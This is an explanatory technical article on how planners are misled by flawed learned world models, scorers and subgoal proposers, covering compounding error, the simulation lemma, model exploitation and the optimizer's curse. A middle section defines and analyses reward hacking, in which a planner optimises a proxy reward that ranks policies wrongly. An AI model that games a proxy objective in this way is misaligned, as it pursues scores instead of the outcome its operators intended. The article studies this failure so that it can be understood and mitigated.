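# How Learned Reward Models and Subgoal Proposals Mislead Planners

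## How planners use learned predictions, scores and subgoals

A planner is a procedure that compares possible courses of action by their predicted results before acting. Examples include chess programs, robots that simulate a movement before making it, and software that has a language model try several lines of reasoning and keeps the best. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, trace the idea to the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers mostly wrote by hand the equations or simulators that predicted what an action would do. Neural networks now learn such models from recorded data, which makes planning possible where nobody can write the rules down. But the planner can also fail in a new way, by searching among futures that a flawed model has predicted and acting on whichever looks best.

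### A robot in two rooms

In this example, a floor of square cells has two rooms, each three cells wide and five deep, separated by a wall one cell thick. The only gap in the wall is a door in the top row. A robot stands in the bottom row of the left room, against the wall. Its charger is directly opposite, on the other side of the wall.

The robot's cell is the *state*. Its *actions* are up, down, left and right. The *transition* is the rule for the next state: a move onto open floor shifts the robot one cell, and a move into the wall leaves it where it was. The *reward* is 1 for the move that reaches the charger, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. Together with a discount factor, these form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the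 robot got there. Transitions can also be random. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal version in which each pair of state and action has a probability distribution over next states.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

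G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. The robot's shortest route is four moves up, two right and four down. The reward arrives on the tenth move, so with γ = 0.9 the starting cell is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, under the best policy. The doorway is five moves from the charger and is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) interprets the discount as a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends at each step. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

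Value can also be written recursively, because the return from one state is the immediate reward plus γ times the return from the next. Many methods learn values by moving each state's estimate towards this sum, using the current estimate for the next state. An error in one state's estimate can therefore spread to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

### Predicting, scoring and proposing

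A robot that makes ten moves, with four choices for each, has 1,048,576 possible sequences, and exactly one gets it to the charger. Learned models can help with this search in three ways.

A *predictor*, or world model, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Suppose the robot's world model was trained mostly on open floor and predicts that "right" always moves the robot one cell to the right. The planner then finds a two-move plan straight through the wall, with a predicted return of 0.9, and chooses it over the real route at 0.39. The robot hits the wall, replans with the same model, and hits it again. If the model instead wrongly predicts that the door will block the robot, the planner finds no plan that reaches the charger.

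A *scorer* is any learned function that rates a state or a plan. The robot needs one when it looks fewer than ten moves ahead, because every plan of, say, five moves earns a reward of 0. An accurate value function rates the plan that ends in the doorway highest. Straight-line distance to the charger rates staying at the start above reaching the doorway, because the starting cell is two cells from the charger and the doorway is more than four. A planner with that scorer keeps the robot against the wall even if its world model is perfect.

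A *proposer* suggests subgoals or candidate plans for the planner to consider. A subgoal is an intermediate state to reach on the way to the goal. If the proposer suggests the doorway, the ten-move problem becomes two five-move problems with 1,024 sequences each, and the search shrinks by a factor of about 500. People accept the risk of a bad suggestion because of this saving. A bad suggestion might be a cell inside the wall, where the robot can never stand, or the far corner of the left room, which the robot can reach but which doesn't help it get to the goal.

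One network may do more than one of these jobs. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a coarse world model predicts far ahead, and its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for a second planner that works out the detailed movements. Zhao and colleagues group predicted next states and proposed subgoals together as "targets" that a generator produces. The two are still worth distinguishing, because a model can correctly predict what every action does and still propose a bad subgoal.

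### Planning at decision time and training on imagined experience

The robot described so far plans at decision time. It searches from its current state, acts, observes the result, and searches again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. Its most common form, model predictive control, picks a sequence of actions and usually carries out only the first few before replanning. Frequent replanning matters with a learned model because the planner looks several steps ahead by feeding the model's predictions back into it, so small errors build up. A new observation removes this accumulated error, but it does not correct a consistent error in the model, as the robot at the wall shows.

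Searching before every move is slow. The alternative is to plan in the background, using the world model to generate imagined experience and training a policy or value function on it. The classic method is Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1990. As Murphy sets it out, the simplest version repeats a short cycle:

1. Take a real action and record the result.
2. Update the estimated value of that action in that state.
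3. Update the world model with the same result.
4. Pick state-action pairs from memory, ask the model what follows, and update their values as if this had really happened.

If the robot reaches the charger once by chance, the real experience raises the value of only the last move. The imagined updates then raise the values of earlier moves, back through the doorway and into the left room, without a second trip. In a small deterministic world, where the model is a table of what happened, this amounts to replaying memories. A neural network also makes predictions about cases that were not in its training data, and those predictions can introduce errors.

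When the model makes a false prediction, decision-time planning produces a bad plan for the current situation. Background planning uses the prediction to update value estimates, so the error can spread to other states and, as Zhao and colleagues warn, destabilise learning. The robot would then head for the wall even without searching, because its learned values would favour that route.

### Three ways to search

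The *cross-entropy method* suits continuous actions, such as the force of a motor. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each through the world model and scores the predicted outcomes. It keeps the best few, the "elites", refits the centre and spread of the distribution to them, and draws again. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the sequence at the centre of the distribution. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, draw 300 sequences per round, keep 30 and run up to 30 rounds, for a total of up to 9,000 sequences per plan. They note that the method may settle on a plan that is only locally best and works less well as the number of action dimensions grows. A related method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), starts each search from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step.

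*Beam search* builds plans one step at a time. It extends every partial plan it holds by each possible action, scores the results, keeps a fixed number of the best and discards the rest. This limits computation but makes the search depend heavily on scores for unfinished plans. With a beam of two distinct cells and the straight-line scorer, the robot's search never gets past the second row, because each step towards the door scores worse than staying near the wall.

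*Monte Carlo tree search* grows a tree of possible futures and spends its effort unevenly. Each pass walks down the tree, at every state choosing the action *a* with the highest

Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average result of that action so far, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts tries of the action, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has tried few times. When the search reaches a new state, it adds the state to the tree, estimates its value with a scorer or by playing on, and uses the estimate to update the averages along the path that led there. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, one neural network acts as both scorer and proposer by supplying value estimates and a prior over moves. AlphaZero predicts the results of moves using the exact rules of the game, while its successor, MuZero, also learns the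 predictor.

### What the scorer measures

A *reward model* estimates the reward for a state, an action or a finished piece of work. Developers train one when nobody can write the reward as a formula, often using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A *value function* estimates the whole return from a state onwards. For example, the doorway has a reward of 0 but a value of 0.66, so a planner that treated the reward as the value would not favour going there.

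In planning over text, the state is the question plus the reasoning so far, and each action appends another step. The planner therefore needs no learned predictor of the next state, and errors come from the language model that proposes the steps and from the scorer that rates them. An outcome reward model rates only the finished answer, while a *process reward model* rates partial reasoning, so a search can drop a bad line of reasoning early. Some process reward models predict whether the latest step is correct. Others estimate how likely the solution is to reach a correct answer, and only these are value functions in the strict sense.

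For robots working from camera images, a common scorer is distance in a learned space. A *latent world model* predicts in a compressed representation instead of in pixels. It has two parts. An encoder turns an observation *o* into a list of numbers *z*, the latent state, and a predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action. To plan, Maes and colleagues encode a picture of the goal and look for the actions that minimise

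cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted latent state at the end of the plan, ẑ_H, and the encoded goal, z_g. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, instead add up the distance at every predicted step, which favours plans that get close early.

This approach is attractive because it needs no rewards, only recordings of what some agent saw and did. Training moves the predicted latent state closer to the encoding of the observation that actually followed. If the encoder is trained on this objective alone, it can give every image the same code, which makes prediction perfect but puts every state at distance zero from the goal. LeWorldModel prevents this with an extra training term that spreads the codes out, while *DINO-WM* (2024) uses a pretrained image encoder and keeps it fixed.

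Neither remedy ties latent distance to the number of moves between two states. Pictures of the robot on opposite sides of the wall look much alike, even if it takes many moves to get from one side to the other. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) addresses this by keeping the latent predictor but replacing the distance with a learned estimate of the remaining cost, though that estimate is also a learned scorer and has its own errors.

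### TwoRoom and PushT

Researchers often test these planners on two small simulated tasks. TwoRoom is the robot example with smooth movement, seen from above. In the original version, by Sobal and colleagues, the image is 64 pixels square, the wall and door are fixed, and the agent has 200 steps to get within 1.4 pixels of a random point in the other room. In LeWorldModel's test, the agent starts at a point on a recorded trip and has 50 actions to reach the point 25 steps later. The recorded trips average 92 steps, so a 25-step stretch may not go through the door. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* counts any finish within 16 pixels of the goal as a success. TwoRoom success rates from different papers may therefore not measure the same thing. *DINO-WM* uses a nearly identical task called Wall.

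In PushT, an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface into a target position. *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026) traces the task to a 2021 paper on imitation learning, and its popularity to *Diffusion Policy* (2023). In that early form, the target never moves, and the score measures how much of it the block covers. In the planning version in *DINO-WM*, the goal changes from trial to trial, and both the block and the pusher have to match it within 25 steps. A green T still appears in the picture, but only as a visual landmark. The agent can push but not pull, so it may have to circle round the block before making progress, just as the robot has to walk away from its charger to reach the door.

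In many of these tests, the goal comes from later in the same recording as the start. Maes and colleagues, who build this protocol into their stable-worldmodel test platform, point out that some sequence of actions did reach the goal, so a failure is due to the planner or its models rather than to the task being impossible.

### Four faults

No such guarantee covers the intermediate states a planner selects. An *overestimated* state has a score above its true value, which draws the search towards it. An *underestimated* state has a score below its true value, so the planner may discard it before exploring the states beyond it. An *unreachable* subgoal is one the robot cannot reach in the steps allowed. An *undesirable* subgoal is within reach, but getting there leaves the robot no better off, or worse. For example, a robot that needs a charger can easily enter a closet that has no charger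 and whose door locks behind it. Errors in the world model can produce any of these four problems. They can also lead to model exploitation, in which the plan that scores best in the model is not the best one in the real environment.

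## When an inaccurate world model reverses the ranking of plans

A planner can choose the better of two plans even when it misjudges how much each is worth, as long as it ranks them correctly. The robot at the wall failed because a gross error in its world model led it to rank walking through the wall above going through the door. Much smaller errors can also reverse the ranking over a long plan, because each prediction builds on the one before.

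### How a small error grows

Take a state that varies continuously, such as the position of a robot arm, and suppose each prediction misses the true next position by at most a distance e. The second prediction then starts from a slightly wrong position. The real dynamics would carry the true and the predicted position to different places, at most L times as far apart as before, where L depends on the task. The model then adds a new miss of up to e. After K steps the total error is at most

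e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)),

which is the bound that *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) gives for models that predict one step at a time.

Suppose e is 1 centimetre. With L = 1, the error is at most 10 centimetres after ten steps and 20 after twenty. With L = 1.2, the limits are about 26 and 187 centimetres. With L = 0.8, the error never passes 5 centimetres, because the dynamics shrink the existing error by at least a fifth at each step, which at 5 centimetres offsets the 1 centimetre the model can add.

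Learned models show a similar range of behaviour. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models over long predictions. MoSim's error started fairly low but grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three changed less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

An alternative is to train a model to predict K steps ahead at once, so that no intermediate predictions are fed back into it. However, *Beyond Myopic World Models* points out that a K-step jump is harder to learn than a single step.

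In a world of separate cells, a model errs by giving probability to the wrong cell. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action (the *total variation distance*). If δ is 0.01, the predicted and real distributions overlap by at least 99% after one step. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − δ)^t, or about 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred.

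### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, converts such errors into errors in value. It compares the value V of a policy in the real environment with the value V̂ of the same policy in the model. Write h for 1/(1 − γ), the *effective horizon*. This is the sum of all the discount weights, so it is also the most a policy can earn if every reward lies between 0 and 1. When the model's rewards are exact, the usual form of the lemma is

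|V − V̂| ≤ γδh².

The error in a plan's predicted return can grow with the square of the horizon h, because the model can err at every step and each error can affect all the rewards that follow. Errors in the predicted rewards themselves add to it only in proportion to h.

The usual proof has a flaw that matters at long horizons. It charges a new δ at every step, even after the model and the real environment have completely parted, so the misplaced probability can add up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, tracked the remaining agreement instead and proved that

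|V − V̂| ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

A simple example reaches this bound exactly, so no tighter bound holds without further assumptions. In the real environment, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the model, each step has probability δ of moving to a state that gives no reward, so the model error acts like extra discounting.

With δ = 0.01 the two bounds compare as follows.

| Discount γ | Effective horizon h (also the highest possible value) | Usual bound | Tight bound |
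|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the usual bound is about ten times the highest possible value, so it rules nothing out. Even under the tight bound, a 1% error per step can lead to a loss of about 8% of the highest possible value at a horizon of 10 and half of it at a horizon of 100.

Both bounds apply to one fixed policy. A planner picks whichever policy scores best in the model, and the value of that policy can fall short of the best policy's by up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy by the full bound and underestimate the best one by the same amount.

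### Model exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines *model exploitation* by order instead of size. Write J for a policy's expected return in the real environment and Ĵ for its expected return in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The route through the door and the walk through the wall are such a pair.

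A model can be wrong about every value and still rank policies correctly. In one of the paper's examples, with three states and two actions, the model mixes the real transition probabilities with 30% pure chance. It misplaces up to 14% of the probability, yet it correctly ranks all the policies in the comparison, which differ only in how often they choose the first action.

A more accurate world model doesn't always plan better. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel on the TwoRoom task, tested three versions of the model whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. For nearby goals, the more accurate versions planned better. For distant goals, the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions, and the one with the lowest one-step error did worst. The world model may not be the only cause, since LeWorldModel scores plans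 by latent distance, which has its own faults.

### Why nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

The paper's main theorem needs four conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, with at least two to choose from.
- Some policies differ in value, both in the real environment and in the model. Otherwise there is nothing to rank.
- The two rankings are not identical, counting ties. This is the sense in which the model is "imperfect".
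- The set of policies is rich. It contains some randomised policy together with every slight variation of it.

Under these conditions a reversed pair always exists. The argument has four steps.

1. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, because the value solves a set of linear equations. Such functions are smooth, and their behaviour in one small region fixes their behaviour everywhere.
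2. At almost any policy, the real value has a direction of steepest increase, and so does the modelled value. The two directions may be the same, opposite, or neither.
3. If they are not the same, some small change to the policy raises the real value and lowers the modelled one. Take one small step that way and one small step the other way, and the two resulting policies form a reversed pair.
4. If the directions are the same throughout the region, step 1 extends this to all randomised policies. The modelled value then rises whenever the real value does, so the rankings are identical, which the third condition excludes.

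The third condition matters more than the paper's title suggests. Two rankings can differ without any reversal only if one has a tie where the other has a clear preference. The theorem adds that there is also a true reversal near any such tie. A crude model that only treats some unequal policies as equal is therefore exploitable too.

The theorem also holds if we consider only policies whose value is within any fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

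The theorem doesn't cover a planner that compares a fixed list of, say, 300 action sequences. Nobody has found general conditions that determine whether such a planner will encounter a reversal. The paper gives a counterexample with three policies in which no imperfect but safe model exists, but this is less worrying than it sounds because no model can rank those policies incorrectly. Whatever the transitions are, one policy always earns the maximum, one always earns nothing and the third falls in between.

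### The link to reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is the same kind of reversal with a different cause. The transitions are correct, but the planner optimises a proxy reward that ranks two policies the opposite way from the true reward. Joar Skalse and colleagues gave this definition in 2022 and proved that, on rich policy sets, every imperfect proxy is hackable. Their proof relies on value being linear in the reward, so that doubling every reward doubles every value. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so the proof fails for world models. The four-step argument above covers both cases because it requires only two value functions, and their disagreement can come from either the rewards or the transitions.

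Every case of exploitation can be turned into a case of hacking. When π is really better but the model ranks π′ higher, we can keep the real transitions and give each state-action pair a new reward equal to its discounted visits under π′ minus its discounted visits under π. Under this reward π′ beats π, but π is still better under the true reward. For the robot, the new reward would be positive for standing at the wall and pushing right, and negative for the steps along the route to the door. Watching the robot push at the wall is therefore not enough to tell whether its world model or its reward is at fault.

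A proxy reward can cause some ranking reversals that an inaccurate world model cannot. Suppose the true reward is 1 for every "right" action in any cell, and the proxy reward is 1 for every "left" action. The proxy reverses the ranking of "always go right" and "always go left". No error in a world model could cause this reversal, because neither policy's reward depends on where the robot ends up.

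### The safe horizon

The theorem guarantees a reversal without saying how large it is. To separate harmful reversals from trivial ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if π is better by more than ε in the real environment and π′ is better by more than ε in the model. For that to happen, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. The tight simulation lemma limits each error. Setting that limit equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the *safe horizon*:

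H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

As long as the effective horizon is no longer than H, no reversal larger than ε can occur, whichever policies the planner compares.

With ε = 1 the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A transition error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so making the model a hundred times more accurate lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold. An effective horizon of 11 means a discount factor of about 0.91, so rewards after step 11 still count, but less the later they come.

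Greater model accuracy extends the horizon so little partly because ε is fixed at 1, which is 9% of the highest possible return at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the tolerance is always a tenth of the highest possible return, the same bound allows 12 steps for the first model and 1,112 for the second.

### How much the bounds leave out

The paper checks the formula on four small world models with γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10. The bound is the largest reversal the formula allows.

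| World model | Error δ | Largest actual reversal | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions have the same effect | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Real transitions mixed with chance | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| First model from a random search | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Second model from a random search | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The bound is too high in every row. The model with the largest error has a far smaller reversal than the model in the row below, so δ predicts poorly how badly a particular model will mislead a planner.

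One reason is that δ is itself a worst case over every state and action. The robot's world model is right everywhere on the open floor, but at the wall it puts all its probability on the wrong cell, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. Calculating δ also requires the real transition probabilities, which the model is usually supposed to supply.

The restriction to finite state spaces also matters, because many current planners predict continuous latent states. A deterministic predictor will almost never predict the next state exactly, and total variation treats a slightly wrong prediction as completely wrong. The distance-based bound is more informative for these models, although L is rarely known. The paper leaves extending its theorem to continuous states for later work.

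Reversing the ranking of two policies does harm only if the gap between their returns is large and the planner ends up with the wrong one. The two policies found in step 3 of the argument may not meet this condition, since their returns may differ by only a millionth. Search makes a harmful reversal more likely than chance would, because it looks for high scores and some scores are high by mistake (the optimizer's curse). *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly argues that compounding error becomes a decision problem once a planner optimises against the model, because the plans it finds may succeed only in the model.

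### The ball in the cup and the acrobot

An early experiment showed a planner being misled by an inaccurate world model. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained neural world models for five simulated bodies, using 500 recorded episodes for each, and planned with the cross-entropy method. In one task, the planner had to swing a ball on a string into a cup, but it tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup.

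The model had learned that the ball and the cup collide, and it ordinarily predicted the collision. But the planner tried hundreds of action sequences and found one for which the model predicted no collision. On another task, the planner found actions that made a humanoid float in mid-air. The learned models often predicted more reward than the planner actually received, while the true simulator rarely did.

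Planning with a learned model failed outright only for the humanoid. For the other four bodies, it earned only slightly less reward than planning with the true simulator, so exploitation did not ruin most of the tasks. Lutter and colleagues also found that prediction error was a poor way to choose between trained models. Training on longer predicted sequences kept lowering the error, but the planners did best with models trained on three to five steps. With the ball and cup, only a model with coarse time steps earned a high reward, although its error was ten times that of models with finer steps. The exact path of the ball after a bounce hardly mattered, as long as the model did not let the ball go through the cup.

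A more recent measurement, in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), gave much better results. The planner generates five candidate plans from a learned policy and improves each by following the slope of its predicted return. It carries out one action and then replans. On Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke write that this is probably due to a sufficiently short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step.

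The horizon is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since their settings list 15 steps and the ball-in-cup planner looked 19 steps ahead. The tasks also differ. Lutter and colleagues found exploitation most often where two moving bodies touch, and the acrobot doesn't come into contact with anything. Dream-MPC also searches less, querying its world model 75 times per decision in this version, compared with 120,000 times for an older sampling planner in the same comparison. Fewer queries give it fewer chances to find a flaw in the model, and its plans stay close to what the learned policy would do.

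The measurement also covers only the plans the agent carried out. Predicted and actual returns could match perfectly even if the model underrated a better plan that the agent never tried. The result is therefore good evidence that the model did not badly overrate the chosen plans on this task, but weak evidence about how it ranked the others. Spieler and Behnke note that their models may be less accurate in other environments.

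### Planning less far ahead

If errors grow with the horizon, the direct remedy is to shorten it. In 2015 Nan Jiang and colleagues showed that a planner with a model learned from little data can do better by using a smaller discount factor than the one that really applies. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare the problem to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible formula fits the noise in a small sample. With enough plans to choose from, a planner will find one that suits the model's mistakes. They prove that a planner restricted to a smaller set of policies loses at most

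(what the best policy in the set gives up) + 2 × (the largest model error on any policy in the set).

A larger set reduces the first term and raises the second. Shortening the horizon is one way to make the set smaller. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, cutting the effective horizon from 100 to 10 loses at most 90 units of return, and it makes the factor multiplying the model's statistical error 100 times smaller. That error also shrinks with more data, which weakens the case for a short horizon.

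Arumugam and colleagues repeated Jiang's experiment on random worlds with ten states, two actions and a true discount of 0.99. They learned models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short recorded trajectories and planned with a range of discounts. Intermediate discounts worked best, and the best discount rose with the amount of data. By contrast, the theoretical bound implies that a discount of 0, which means ignoring everything after the next reward, is best when there are fewer than 50,000 samples of each transition.

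Requiring the planner to assume that it would sometimes act at random had almost the same effect as shortening its horizon. Limiting the complexity of the policy also helped in a simulated moon landing. Alternatively, a planner can keep its long horizon and either penalise uncertain predictions or plan for the worst case.

Even when shortening the horizon works, it can make the robot choose a small early reward over a larger later one. Suppose the robot can also collect a reward of 0.1 on its third move, without leaving the left room, and that this ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, that option is worth 0.08 and the charger 0.39, so the robot goes to the charger. With γ = 0.5, the small reward is worth 0.025 and the charger 0.002, so the robot takes the small reward. A shorter horizon also doesn't fix a large local error. The false route through the wall takes only two moves, so it fits within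 almost any horizon.

Many planners instead shorten the horizon by cutting off their predictions after a fixed number of steps. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only this number, using the same trained models. The best setting was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the default of six, and planning took three to five times as much computation.

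But a short planning horizon can cause failures even without model error. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) replaced the learned model with the real simulator on 16 robot-arm tasks and let the planner look five steps ahead. Success fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at the longer distance, so almost all of the failure came from the short horizon. A plan that ends well before the target may have to move away from it first, and good and bad plans may end up about equally far from it.

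In that setting, the learned model again ranked an expert's actions reliably when it predicted as far as the target, up to at least twenty steps. Predicting as far as the goal also raised success on whole tasks from 30% to 47%, despite the accumulated errors. Alrasheed and colleagues gave their planner only a distance to a target image, which probably explains much of the contrast with *HaM-World*, where the measure was return. The best horizon for a learned model depends on how fast its errors grow and on whether a short plan already shows progress.

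A common compromise is to predict a few steps and add a learned value for the last predicted state. TD-MPC2, one of the planners that Spieler and Behnke build on, predicts only three steps ahead and uses a value function for everything after that. The world model's errors then have little time to grow, and the ranking of plans depends much more on the scorer's errors.

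## Why search favours overestimated states

A scorer can be right on average about every plan and still, on average, overrate the plan a planner picks. Suppose two plans are both worth 0, and each score is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance. At least one score is +1 in three cases out of four, so the higher score averages 0.5. With ten such plans, the highest score is +1 in all but one of 1,024 cases, so the plan the planner picks is almost always worth less than its score.

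### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Write vᵢ for the true value of plan i and sᵢ for its score, and suppose each score is unbiased, meaning that it averages vᵢ. Then

average of max(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ max(v₁, …, vₙ).

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the equivalent result for costs from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. Here the maximum of the averages is the highest true value of any plan. The winner's true value cannot exceed this, so on average the winner's score is at least as high as its true value. It is strictly higher whenever noise can change which plan wins. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution.

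The size of the excess does. Suppose all n plans have the same true value and their errors are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), with standard deviation σ. The chance that one error stays below x standard deviations is Φ(x), so the chance that all n do is Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest error, whose average is

σ × n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the bell curve. The integral has no simple formula, but computers can evaluate it, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* does for samples of up to 200 and DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, do for much larger ones.

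| Plans compared | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans. A planner that tries 1,000 plans instead of 10 overrates its choice by about twice as much. A common approximation, √(2 ln n) for n plans, gives 4.29 standard deviations instead of 3.85 when n is 10,000. DasGupta and colleagues advise against using it unless n is enormous.

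When all the plans have the same true value, the chosen plan falls short of its score, but the curse does no other harm because no better plan was available. It leads to a worse choice when the plans' true values differ and the planner picks a plan that scored too high by chance over a better one.

### When true values differ

When options differ more in true value, the one with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated less. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and a noise of 1. Their original figures understated the effect, and *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right ones. With equal true values, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. With a spacing of 1, the average excess is 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. With a spacing of 3, the excess is 0.07, and the best option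 wins 98% of the time.

A planner usually compares plans whose values are scattered around some average. Suppose that scatter is also Gaussian, with standard deviation s, and the noise in the scores has standard deviation e. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show that the winner's lead over the average plan is then real only in the proportion

s² / (s² + e²).

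If the noise in the scores is three times as large as the scatter in the plans' true values, a tenth of the top-scoring plan's lead over the average plan is real. With a scatter of 1, the top-scoring of ten plans scores about 4.9 above the average plan but is 0.5 better. The top-scoring of 1,000 plans scores about 10.2 above average but is 1.0 better. The larger search still finds a better plan here, but the overstatement grows from 4.4 to 9.2.

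Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and a small set of test questions was used to pick the winner. With 16 questions, the winner's real lead over the average version was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Across test sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula's prediction of this proportion was off by 0.064 on average. Some rewrites were far worse than would be expected from a bell curve, and replacing the curve with the actual spread of effects cut the average error to 0.034.

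The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to multiply each measured lead by the proportion of it that is likely to be real. In one check with 16 questions, this *shrinkage* cut the average overstatement from 5.0 percentage points to within 0.6. But if every score is equally noisy, shrinkage reduces all the leads by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking, so the planner chooses the same plan with a better estimate of its value.

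### Shared errors and unequal noise

The table of excesses assumes independent errors. Only errors that differ between plans affect the choice, so a scorer that rates every plan 5 points too high leaves the ranking unchanged. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of ρ, the excesses in the table are multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves them.

A world model's average prediction error can be a poor guide to how much it will mislead a search. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) tested four families of latent world models on four tasks, comparing 300 action sequences from each of 256 starting points per task. It split each model's error into a part common to all the sequences from one starting point and a part specific to each sequence. The common part made up most of the squared error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of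 those 14, removing only the specific part improved the ranking of the sequences more than removing only the common part, even though it left more total error.

Noise does more damage when some states are scored less reliably than others. If a scorer is accurate on familiar states and erratic on unfamiliar ones, the highest scores come disproportionately from the unfamiliar states. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) found this in Atari video games in *Improve Agents without Retraining*. They took trained agents that already played at superhuman level and added a tree search that looked ahead using the game's exact rules. The only learned part of the search was the value function, which scored the state at the end of each branch. In several games the search lowered the agent's score instead of raising it, sometimes to that of random play.

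One example comes from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball from falling. The agent's own values correctly favoured moving left. The game was still nearly lost after that move, and the value function correctly rated the resulting state low. But it overrated the states that the other moves led to, which the agent had seldom visited in training, so the search chose to move right.

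The size of this bias follows from the table. With four actions and three steps there are 64 branches, of which 16 start with the agent's usual action and 48 with another. Suppose all of them have the same true value, and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1 for the first group and 2 for the second. The best score then averages 1.8 above the true value in the first group and 4.5 above it in the second, which gives unfamiliar actions an advantage of 2.7. Hallak and colleagues estimate this advantage from how inconsistent the value estimates are, discount it for depth, and subtract it from the unfamiliar branches. With this correction, game scores rose as the search went deeper, and in several games they more than doubled.

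### Hallucinated values in Dyna

In all these cases, the planner's overestimate of a plan affects only one decision. Background planning, as in Dyna, can make an overestimate permanent. If the world model predicts a next state that cannot exist, the imagined update uses that state's estimated value. Real experience never corrects this estimate, because the agent can never reach the state.

Suppose the robot beside the wall has learned correct values for every real cell, but its value function still assigns the starting value of 1 to the cell inside the wall. The model predicts that "right" leads into the wall, so an imagined update moves the value of "right" towards 0.9 × 1. When the robot actually pushes right, it stays where it is and earns nothing. The real update then moves the value towards 0.9 times the best value in the robot's own cell, which is now the inflated value of "right".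 If real and imagined updates alternate and each goes halfway to its target, the value of "right" settles between 0.81 and 0.86, although pushing at the wall once and then taking the real route is worth only 0.35.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a Dyna agent may reinforce a wrong value many times if its model stores an incorrect transition. The book's sample code makes ten imagined updates for each real one by default.

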